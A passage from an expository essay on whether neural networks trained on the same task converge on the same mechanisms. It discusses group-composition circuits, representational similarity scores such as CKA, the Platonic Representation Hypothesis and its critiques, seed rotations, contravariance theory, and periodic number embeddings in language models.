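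Weak universality also has mathematical support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. In groups where the order of the elements being combined does not matter, the random seed determines which representation a neuron learns, as it determines the frequencies in modular addition. The proof covers simplified networks that square each neuron's summed input and are trained on every pair of inputs.

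The theorem does not guarantee that a neuron's values cluster by coset. In the three-cup group, each neuron in effect moves an arrow with the standard representation and measures it along a fixed line. An arrow pointing to a corner of the triangle can reach only three positions, so the neuron's values cluster by coset. Arrows in most other directions can reach six positions, one for each shuffle.

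### Explanations that prove something

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with a method from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which turns an explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network. Wu and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
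2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in that network.
3. Use the weights to calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

If the right answer for a pair leads by 5 and the real network could reduce that lead by at most 3, it must get that pair right. If it could reduce the lead by 8, the program has proved nothing about that pair. A false explanation can make the proven accuracy too low but never too high. Trying all 14,400 pairs gives the exact accuracy without any explanation, so the program also has to be faster than that.

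Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks to compose permutations of five objects. Checking every pair of permutations took 2.20 seconds on average and showed an average accuracy of 100 percent. The ρ-set program took 0.75 seconds and proved an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks. It proved nothing about the accuracy of about half of the networks, and the coset program proved nothing about any of them.

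A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a bound of zero is only weak evidence against one, because the program may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Values clustered by coset in all 100 networks, so the coset account was at least partly right. A successful intervention, however, is only weak evidence for an explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, the results went in the same direction. The improvement with absolute values is therefore less decisive than it seemed.

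The bounds help researchers tell whether the networks themselves differ or only the published explanations do. If one program can prove high accuracy for many networks when given only each neuron's representation and ρ-set, those networks share a mechanism at that level of detail, even if researchers have explained them in different ways. If the program succeeds for only some networks, researchers have a reason to check whether the others work differently.

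Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks departed from the ρ-set circuit. In some, neurons that should have measured the points along the same line used different lines. These networks had higher error and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of points, and may have approximated the full sum much as Yip and colleagues' networks approximated an integral. The 45 networks are the best candidates for different realizers, since they also solve the task. But their neurons still use single representations and cluster by coset, so they look more like imperfect versions of the same circuit than like a different algorithm.

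## How similarity between representations is measured

Networks that add numbers or compose shuffles are small enough for researchers to work out what single neurons do. For larger models, researchers often compare whole layers using a single score of representational similarity. Here a representation is the set of activations that a layer produces for a list of inputs, not the matrices called representations in group theory. Researchers can calculate such a score without identifying features or circuits, so they can apply it to hundreds of pairs of models. But the same pair can be similar by one score and dissimilar by another.

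### Two scores

Suppose that a layer has a single unit, so its activations place each input somewhere on a line. Three networks place six pictures as follows:

| Network | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| R | 18 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour overlap of two networks is the fraction of a picture's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both, averaged over all the pictures. With k = 1, the overlap between P and Q is 1, because both put the cat next to the dog, the car next to the lorry and the oak next to the pine. With k = 2, it falls to 0.5, because every picture has a different second neighbour in each network. The cat's, for example, is the car in P and the oak in Q.

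Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, takes account of every pair of pictures and of how similar they are. We first subtract each network's average activation, which is 4.5 for P and Q. For each pair of pictures i and j, we then multiply their two activations (in a layer with many units, we add up the products). If we call the results K in one network and L in the other,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

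For the cat and the car, the product is 2.25 in P and −15.75 in Q, so they are slightly alike in P and strongly opposed in Q. Over all pairs, the CKA of P and Q is only 0.26, although each item has the same nearest neighbours in both.

P and R score 1 on both measures because R is P flipped and doubled in size. Rotating the representation in a layer with more than one unit also doesn't change either score.

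### Plato's cave

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a sufficiently capable model of either will recover the structure of the world that produced them.

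Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. If a vision model places one picture near two others, a matching language model should place its caption near the captions of those two. Better language models matched vision models better, but the highest overlap was 0.16. On average, the models shared fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours among the 1,024 pictures, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is a lot. They had tried CKA first and found "a very weak trend". They thought CKA was too strict because it also counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

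A vision model and a language model are different kinds of system, so similarity between their representations is evidence about ordinary multiple realizability more than about the radical thesis. But researchers use the same similarity scores to compare models trained from different random seeds, and the scores turned out to have problems.

### Similarity by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One cause is layer width. When a layer has very many units, the activations for any two inputs tend to be nearly at right angles. Two unrelated wide networks will then both represent each input as similar to itself and little else, and CKA counts this shared pattern as similarity.

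The other cause is depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Suppose that each pair of unrelated layers has an independent 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.3. The chance of at least one such score is then about 4 percent for two models with two layers each and 76 percent for two models with twelve layers each.

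Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers, using the real pairing of pictures and captions, and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one. Use the same shuffle for all layers, recalculate every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores and the real one from lowest to highest, and take the 191st of the 201 as the threshold. Unrelated models would exceed it at most 5 percent of the time.
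5. Replace the real score with (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or with zero if it does not exceed the threshold.

A score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score depends on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on the width of the layers. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

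### Coarse and fine neighbours

The ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 pictures make up about 1 percent of the set, and they may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for much larger sets. The overlap between the neighbours found by the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. In a large set, both models may find good matches for a picture of a car but choose different ones. The vision model may find another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption that names the same model of car.

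Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in sets of one million and 15 million, so some agreement survives in large sets. The overlap between vision and language also held steady when k stayed at 1 percent of the set as the set grew. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions raised agreement, but the gain levelled off at 100 to 250 words.

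Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why networks might agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They suppose that every input has a few attributes, such as being furry, and that a network represents an input as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. Cats and dogs share many attributes, so they are close together in any good network. But the weights vary between networks. If furriness has a weight of 1 in one network and 2 in another, it adds 1 to the similarity of two furry animals in the first and 4 in the second. Two networks could therefore have the same features but different distances. In support, Bangachev and colleagues report that features from sparse autoencoders often agree across models better than the activations they came from.

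### What the surviving scores compare

Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) points out that we therefore can't tell which of these differences matters by comparing the two. The paper adds a global score that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Suppose the tree for network P runs cat, dog, car, lorry, oak, pine, and the tree for Q runs cat, dog, oak, pine, car, lorry. They have three of their five links in common, so their overlap is 0.6.

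After calibration, tree overlap generally rose with the models' capability, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues then made both scores depend on distance. After adjusting for overall scale, they gave a shared link less credit if its length differed between the networks. At the loosest of their three main settings, a link twice as long in one network as in the other received half credit. At the middle setting, a difference of 1 percent cut the credit to 0.37. Both scores fell as the settings became stricter, and their trends with capability flattened. On this evidence, models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and across the whole set, but much less on how far apart the inputs are.

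In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) questioned in *From Plato to Aristotle* whether the tree is a global measure. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In P and Q, the three shared links are exactly those between nearest neighbours. In the real models, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 percent of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in at least 93 percent of the model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

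### Whether global convergence disappeared

Shi and colleagues also challenged the February result. They calculate that the average CKA after shuffling is

√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of inputs and d₁ and d₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers, roughly the number of directions in which their activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have a chance level of 0.10, and two with an effective dimension of 400 have a chance level of 0.39.

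The layers with the highest chance level may not be the ones with the highest real score. Suppose a small model has a top score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.33. A larger model has a top score of 0.50, but another of its layers has a high effective dimension, which raises the threshold to 0.35. Its calibrated score is 0.23, so it now looks less similar than the small model. If the layers that scored 0.50 had a threshold of 0.10, calibrating them alone would give 0.44.

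The table shows how strongly a language model's CKA with vision models rose with its size in each of four model families, measured by a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

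Their diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The trend in LLaMA-1 also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, and they had not predicted this. They had only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and all four model families are several years old. Preprocessing matters at least as much as calibration. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the trend in BLOOMZ's middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Even the trend that survived every earlier criticism can therefore depend on whether extreme activations are clipped.

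More broadly, Shi and colleagues propose the Lattice Representation Hypothesis. One test of agreement is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is stronger than agreement on their order, which is stronger than agreement on neighbours or on spanning trees. Neither of the last two implies the other, so the tests form a branching order (a lattice) instead of a single scale. According to the hypothesis, the set of tests two networks pass defines what they have in common, and the earlier papers disagreed because they used different tests. This repeats the point about grain, but here mathematicians can prove which descriptions are finer than others.

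### Two seeds and a rotation

Shi and colleagues also compared four pairs of Pythia-410M language models trained from different seeds, a comparison closer to the radical thesis. As the set of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell by about 91 percent, while the trend for the seed pairs implies a fall of only about 4 percent. Four pairs is a small sample, but the agreement between seeds does not seem limited to coarse categories.

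In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (May 2026) tried to identify what models trained from different random seeds have in common. McCann studied a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters that tracks nested brackets, and nine seeds of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed, used it to reconstruct the activations of another, and measured the explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. The result was negative in most layers of Pythia, and the lowest layer average was −2.11.

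McCann then found the rotation that best mapped the second network's activations onto the first's. With that correction alone, the same autoencoder reached 0.85 to 0.99 in Pythia and about 0.98 in the bracket networks. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones.

A rotation can be a trivial difference. One network might use its first unit for bracket depth and its second for bracket type, while another mixes the two in both units. If the second network's later layers undo the mixing, the networks do the same thing. In McCann's bracket networks, one can rotate the running total that passes between layers and adjust the weights so that the outputs stay the same. Networks that differ only by such a rotation are no more different than networks whose units are in a different order.

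McCann concludes that trained networks of the same design compute the same function up to a rotation. But the reconstruction scores are weak evidence that these networks share features. In the bracket networks, the autoencoder also explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in random noise with matching averages and covariances. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two seeds' activations have similar overall statistics.

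A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same inputs in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation in each layer was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Depending on the layer, between 15 and 51 percent of features had a correlation of at least 0.5.

McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared the directions that their features write to. Even without a rotation, the best matches had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers of Pythia. This is hard to reconcile with random rotations, which in 512 dimensions would leave most directions nearly at right angles to where they had been. The similarity may be high because the autoencoders started from the same random directions and kept many of them.

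The circuits matched less well than the activations. McCann searched for the reordering, rescaling and rotation that would bring one bracket network's weights closest to another's, and the largest remaining error was more than 260 times the limit set in advance. The effects of disabling ten components in one network correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in another, although the networks' outputs were almost the same. The networks share a design and a function but respond differently to damage, which is some of the better evidence for the radical thesis, though it comes from four pairs of very small networks.

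McCann also followed one Pythia-70m network through training. An autoencoder trained on an early version failed on the final one, with an explained variance of −0.86, but a rotation raised this to 0.73. So a single network can change how it encodes information while keeping much of the underlying structure. However, the result covers only one layer of one network, and the network's function changed as it improved.

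### How much a transformation can hide

Two representations agree "up to" a kind of transformation if some transformation of that kind turns one into the other. The more transformations we allow, the less we learn from the agreement.

If we allow only reordering, each unit in one network must match a unit in the other. If we allow rotations, single units no longer have to match, but all the distances between inputs do. If we allow any invertible linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others, the distances can differ too. If we allow any one-to-one function, two networks match perfectly as long as neither gives two inputs the same activations, so P and Q would match.

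A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable parameters, and a linear map has 262,144. With 500 inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of activations in 512 dimensions into almost any other, so a perfect match on those inputs would not be evidence that the representations are similar. A fair test is to fit the transformation on some inputs and check it on many others.

Allowing too few transformations causes the opposite error, such as counting a reordering as a new realizer. Shi and colleagues studied a case where the right choice is debatable. They trained linear autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it with a linear output layer. That layer can compensate for any invertible linear change in the compressed version, so two networks can produce the same outputs from representations with different distances. Without weight decay, none of the 48 pairs of runs met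 the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay and enough data, runs agreed reliably on all three. Larger image networks agreed on neighbours even without weight decay when trained on 250,000 images.

Whether the stretched versions are different realizers depends on what one wants to predict. Stretching does not change the outputs, but a disturbance of a fixed size would affect the two networks differently.

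### What agreement would tell against the radical thesis

Coarse agreement on neighbours is the weakest evidence against radical multiple realizability. Two networks trained to label photographs must both separate cats from cars, so this grouping is nearly part of their function, and a defender of the radical thesis can accept that they share it. Agreement on fine neighbours is stronger evidence when the task does not require such fine distinctions. If both networks still represent the same two cat photographs as most alike, their shared function alone does not explain the match, and someone who has studied one network can predict something about the inside of the other.

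If two networks' representations matched up to rotation, so that the distances between inputs agreed, that would be stronger evidence against radical multiple realizability. A researcher could estimate the rotation from one batch of inputs and then use it to map any direction found in the first network to the second. A long disjunction of different realizers would reduce to one representation and a rotation for each random seed.

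But all of these measures compare states, and the connections that produce or use those states may still differ, as they do for lateral inhibition in crabs and mammals. To count against the radical thesis about circuits, the networks would also have to respond similarly when researchers disable corresponding parts. McCann's networks, trained from different seeds, fell well short of that standard, so the evidence for convergence is stronger for what networks represent than for how they compute it.

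In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (July 2026) argue that similar activations do not establish similar representational content. They draw on a problem that Fodor raised in 1987. Suppose a state becomes active when an animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes wrong, or represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light and is always right. Many philosophers answer that content depends on function. Nicholas Shea, for example, holds that it depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state, and that a system can acquire such functions by learning.

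On that view, two networks could have identical similarity scores and different contents. For example, both might have a state that responds to dogs and to dimly lit horses, which one network uses to choose the label "dog" and the other uses to decide whether a picture shows an animal. Landau and Keren present the February findings as a practical case of the same worry, but chance similarity is a separate problem, because calibration can remove it without determining the state's content.

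The objection matters if we define the shared function by content, as philosophers often do with beliefs, because two matching states would then count as one realizer of one mental kind only if they also had the same content. It matters less if we define the function by inputs and outputs. Landau and Keren recommend tracing what later parts of a network do with a state, as researchers did for modular addition. In that case, the later layers use positions on a circle to score possible sums, so researchers have good grounds for saying what the positions represent. A similarity score between two large models doesn't provide such grounds, because it doesn't show how later layers use a state.

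## Why networks converge, and what that shows about other possible systems

Cars in France have round wheels, and nearly all have the steering wheel on the left. The wheels are round because round wheels roll, so we can expect cars in Japan to have them too. The steering wheel is on the left because people in France drive on the right side of the road. In Japan, where people drive on the left, it is on the right. Someone who had seen only French cars could not tell, just from how alike they are, which feature Japanese cars would share.

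Neural networks may develop the same feature because their task requires it, or because they share training data, a design or an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights). In the first case, very different systems that perform the task, including brains, should have the feature too. In the second, systems without that common cause may lack it. Both kinds of agreement count against the radical thesis, but only the first counts against the ordinary thesis, which concerns unlike systems such as humans and octopuses.

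### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the harder a task is, the fewer systems can perform it and the more alike those systems are likely to be. They call this the contravariance principle. For example, far more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao cites a similar pattern in molecular biology, where changes to important proteins are less likely to be harmless.

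Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. They acknowledge that this makes part of the principle a tautology, since the harder task then cannot have more solutions. But the definition does not guarantee that the remaining solutions are more alike. Suppose ten circuits can perform an easy task, and nine of them are nearly identical. Two networks that each acquire one at random will have dissimilar circuits 18 percent of the time. If a harder task rules out eight of the nine similar circuits, the figure rises to 50 percent. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) raises this objection in a discussion of motor control, where a few very different solutions can be more varied than many similar ones.

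The definition also leaves most pairs of tasks unranked. For example, a network that labels photographs and one that does modular addition cannot do each other's task, so neither task counts as harder.

Cao and Yamins allow that a task may have more than one kind of solution. They distinguish four cases, which they describe in terms of evolution.

| Case | Possible solutions | What evolution produced |
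|---|---|---|
| Unique | All alike, and only one evolutionary path leads to them | One lineage with the solution |
| Convergent | All alike | Similar solutions in distant lineages |
| Contingent | Several unlike ones | Only one of them, through historical accident |
| Multiple | Several unlike ones | Several of them |

They expect a network trained on a task to resemble the brain in the unique and convergent cases, but not in the contingent and multiple ones. The contingent case is the hardest to recognize, because an observer sees only one solution and may conclude that no other would work. Comparing networks trained from different random seeds has the same weakness, because training may keep producing the same circuit even when several would work.

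### Solutions that training avoids

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found that trained recurrent networks reached similar solutions even though the task did not require them to. Recurrent networks process a sequence step by step and feed their activations back into themselves. In one of the paper's three tasks, a network receives occasional upward or downward pulses on three channels and must keep outputting the direction of the latest pulse on each. Trained networks normally have eight stable patterns of activity, one for each combination of directions, arranged like the corners of a cube. A pulse moves the network from one corner to another.

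For each task, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 networks, with ten seeds at each of four scales of starting weights. The networks consistently reached the standard solution. The researchers then trained new networks with a penalty for resembling a standard one. The better a linear map could predict the standard network's activity from the new network's, the larger the penalty. The penalty excluded the part of the activity that directly determines the output, because any network that solves the task needs that part.

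The new networks learned the tasks, but they tended to store information in oscillating activity instead of stable patterns. In the pulse task, one of them had no stable pattern for any of the eight outputs. The new networks usually performed slightly worse than the standard ones under ordinary conditions, although some did better when the input was very noisy. They therefore did not function exactly like the standard networks, but they show that the tasks can be done in another way.

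Qian and Pehlevan attribute the original agreement to a bias in training towards simple solutions, so anyone who trains another network in the usual way can still expect the standard solution. But a brain learns differently and may not have the same bias, and recordings from brains during memory tasks often show activity that keeps changing. All three tasks were simple, and Qian and Pehlevan leave open whether harder ones would allow fewer alternatives.

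### A theorem about minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the informal principle into theorems. They distinguish two ways a layer in one network can align with a layer in another. Both compare the units' values before negative values are set to zero. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's values into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit matches a single unit in the other network, apart from its scale. Weak alignment would not normally guarantee strong alignment, because a linear map can mix units together.

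Their first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, weakly aligned networks must have matching units. When a unit replaces negative totals with zero, its output has a kink at the inputs where the total crosses zero. A linear map can stretch or mix the outputs, but it cannot remove a kink or move it to other inputs. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after this step, their kinks must occur at the same inputs, which requires matching units.

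The argument applies only to units whose kinks matter. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit's axis used if its total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer depends on its output. Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given design can perform the task to a given accuracy, and let d be the number of units in the layer. If two networks are weakly aligned at that layer and the next,

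AxisAlign ≥ m/d

where AxisAlign is the share of one network's units that have a partner in the other. If the task requires 80 used axes in a layer of 100 units, at least 80 percent of the units must match.

The two small networks that compute the absolute value of a number between −1 and 1 show that the bound doesn't cover every unit. Network A has the units max(0, x) and max(0, −x), while Network B has max(0, x) and max(0, x + 1). Because x + 1 is never negative in this range, B's second unit is not used in the theorem's sense. One used axis is therefore enough for the task, and the theorem guarantees a match for only half of the units. Both networks do contain max(0, x), but the rest of their circuits differ.

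Neither network could do the task with fewer units. A single unit could not do it, because its output can only rise or only fall as x increases. Cao and Yamins advise researchers to use networks just large enough for the task, but even such networks can have different circuits, as A and B do.

### From the last layer to the first

The first theorem assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. A second result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, assumes weak alignment only at the final layer, but also requires each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit is redundant. Weak alignment at the final layer then forces strong alignment in the layer before it, and so on back through the network. The proof allows exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small share of possible weight settings. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour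 these exceptions, but they leave the question open.

The name comes from a pattern that Imran Thobani and colleagues reported in 2025. They compared image classifiers trained from different seeds. They found that their layers were nearly linearly related before the networks set negative totals to zero, less so afterwards, and nearly linearly related again at the next layer.

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version:

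share of units that match ≥ 1 − e²(L₁L₂…)² / ((1 − θ)²d)

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, each L limits how much the mismatch can grow one layer back, and θ is how accurate a match has to be. If d is 100, θ is 0.9, e is 0.1 and every L is 2, the theorem guarantees that 96 percent of units match one layer back, 84 percent two layers back and 36 percent three layers back. It guarantees nothing four layers back. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these limits for real networks, so nobody knows how far back the guarantee holds for them.

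Networks can also give the same answers without being weakly aligned at the final layer. Nanda and colleagues' five Clock networks build their scores from different frequencies, and no linear map turns a wave of one frequency into a wave of another. Their final scores are therefore not weakly aligned, so we can't use the theorem to draw conclusions about their earlier layers. A task that specifies the scores themselves, and not just which answer should score highest, would constrain the final layer more.

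### Whether real networks have spare units

Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many trained networks. They point out that a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in a given layer. They also argue that the units added to larger language models can't all be idle, because larger models keep improving. But this shows only that some of the added units are useful, and the bound depends on how many are necessary.

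Small networks can have many more neurons than a task requires. Sager and colleagues' networks, for instance, could do modular addition with the equivalent of about 60 percent of their first-layer neurons.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less favourable still. Yamins and Nayebi extend their results to transformers, where they expect strong alignment inside the MLP layers but not in the running total that passes between layers. If two GPT-2 models were close to weakly aligned and needed half of their MLP neurons, about half of each model's MLP neurons should have partners in the other. Gurnee and colleagues and Nandan and colleagues found partners for only 1 to 6 percent at the usual threshold. They measured matches by correlation rather than AxisAlign, and the main theorems do not cover the activation function GPT-2 uses instead of max(0, x). But the gap is so large that probably either the models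 are far from weakly aligned or most of their MLP neurons are unnecessary.

### Tests with harder versions of one task

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. One of their four tasks was a variant of the pulse task, with versions ranging from 3 to 32 channels. The versions with more channels are harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, because a network that can remember 32 channels can also remember three. Huang and colleagues trained 50 networks on each version and compared how the networks' activity changed over time.

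In all four tasks, the networks' activity over time became more alike as channels were added to make the task harder. Their errors on sequences longer than any in training also became more consistent. But their weights became less alike, even after the researchers reordered the units for the best match. Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make training move the weights further from their random starting values. Harder tasks therefore produce fewer realizers if we describe the mechanism by its activity over time, but more if we describe it by its weights.

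Yamins and Nayebi consider this compatible with their theory because networks with different weights can carry out the same computation, for example when units are reordered, rescaled or redundant. However, Huang and colleagues had already allowed for reordering, and the units in their networks have an S-shaped response, so rescaling one would generally change what the network computes. Redundant units remain a possible explanation.

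Larger networks were more alike in both their activity and their weights, the opposite of what Cao and Yamins's advice would suggest. The result for weights is hard to interpret because Huang and colleagues divided the distance between two networks by the number of weights, which tends to make larger networks look more alike even before training. The result for activity is more informative and suggests that spare units do not have to produce more variety.

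A task may also constrain some parts of a network more than others. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that the neurons producing one rhythm, theta, stayed largely independent of the rest in every training run, while the relations among the neurons for three other rhythms varied. It suggests that this is because the task constrains theta more tightly.

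### Why toy arithmetic is a poor test

If contravariance is right, we should expect variety on easy tasks. Addition modulo 59 is easy, with only 3,481 input pairs, and researchers usually study it in networks with hundreds of units. The principle is therefore consistent with the difference between Clock and Pizza, the changing frequencies, and the different representations that networks learn for other groups. Cao and Yamins warn that simplified tasks "may admit many spurious solutions" and recommend studying difficult, realistic tasks from the start.

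This gives critics of the radical thesis a reason to discount its best examples, but they need a way to measure difficulty that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise they could call any task easy once networks had solved it in different ways. The number m could be that measure, but nobody has estimated it for labelling photographs or predicting text. The principle is also hard to check because it predicts the most agreement on the most difficult tasks, and those are the ones for which researchers are furthest from tracing complete circuits.

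### Periodic numbers in language models

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, changed the training data, design and optimizer one at a time to find out which of them causes language models to agree in how they represent numbers. The models represent each number from 0 to 999 with an embedding, and parts of these embeddings repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The repetitions appear as spikes in a Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly a sequence repeats at each period.

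Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text. These included transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs, and word embeddings that predate today's language models. They even found spikes in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Round numbers are especially common in writing, so the counts peak at regular intervals even without a network.

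A spike can appear even when a network cannot use the pattern. Suppose an embedding consists of one value, the last digit plus B times the number of tens. If B is 0.001, then 47 becomes 7.004 and 38 becomes 8.003, so the last digit is easy to read. If B is 1, both numbers become 11, so the value no longer identifies the last digit. The spike at a period of 10 is equally large in both cases, because the average value of numbers with a given last digit is 1 higher than the average for the digit before.

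To test for usable structure, the researchers trained a linear classifier to read a number's last digit from its embedding. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, scaled so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The networks they compared had about 300 million parameters and were trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The classifier scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings, so it was right about 87 percent of the time. It scored 78 on those of a Gated DeltaNet, a newer kind of recurrent network. On those of an LSTM, an older kind, it did no better than chance, although the LSTM's spike at a period of 10 was larger than the transformer's.

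In this comparison, the transformer and the Gated DeltaNet used a different optimizer from the LSTM. With the LSTM's optimizer they scored 72 and 70, so the optimizer explains only a small part of the gap. The design matters more, since the LSTM also learned usable structure when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total.

They then kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and changed the training text. The spikes remained after every change, but the usable structure did not.

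| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| Cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers in each sequence | 53.0 |
| Cut into windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | About 0 |

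Swapping numbers between texts keeps their order but separates them from the words around them. The large drop in the score suggests that those words carry much of the information. Limiting each sequence to one number keeps the words but prevents the network from learning how numbers occur together, and the score falls by less. Random draws preserve only the frequency of each number, which is enough to produce the spikes but not usable structure.

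The networks share the spikes because they learn from text by people who count in tens. Networks trained on text by people who count in twelves would probably have different spikes. Usable structure depends on the network's design as well as the data. It is not clear that the LSTM is a second realizer of the same function, since it might work out the last digit in a later layer or might be unable to work it out at all.

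Fu and colleagues also trained transformers on addition alone. Some learned sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and others only sums that stay below 1,000. The longer task is harder by Cao and Yamins's definition, since it includes the shorter one. All four networks trained on the longer task, two with each optimizer, developed almost perfect structure for the periods 2, 5 and 10. The networks trained on short sums developed spectra that varied with the optimizer and the seed, and none had usable structure for those periods. This fits contravariance, though the experiment used only two seeds for each optimizer. One of the networks trained on short sums never learned to add pairs outside its training set, so it does not count as another solution.

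Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models divide numbers into tokens. The models split a long number into groups of three digits. When two groups add up to 1,300, the network has to write 300 and carry 1, so each group is a problem in addition modulo 1,000. A short sum fits into a single token and never requires this. Networks trained on six-digit sums in base 10 and base 15 developed structure that matched the factors of the base, but those trained in base 16 developed spikes at arbitrary periods and no usable structure, so difficulty alone does not explain the convergence.

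### Familiar features and human data

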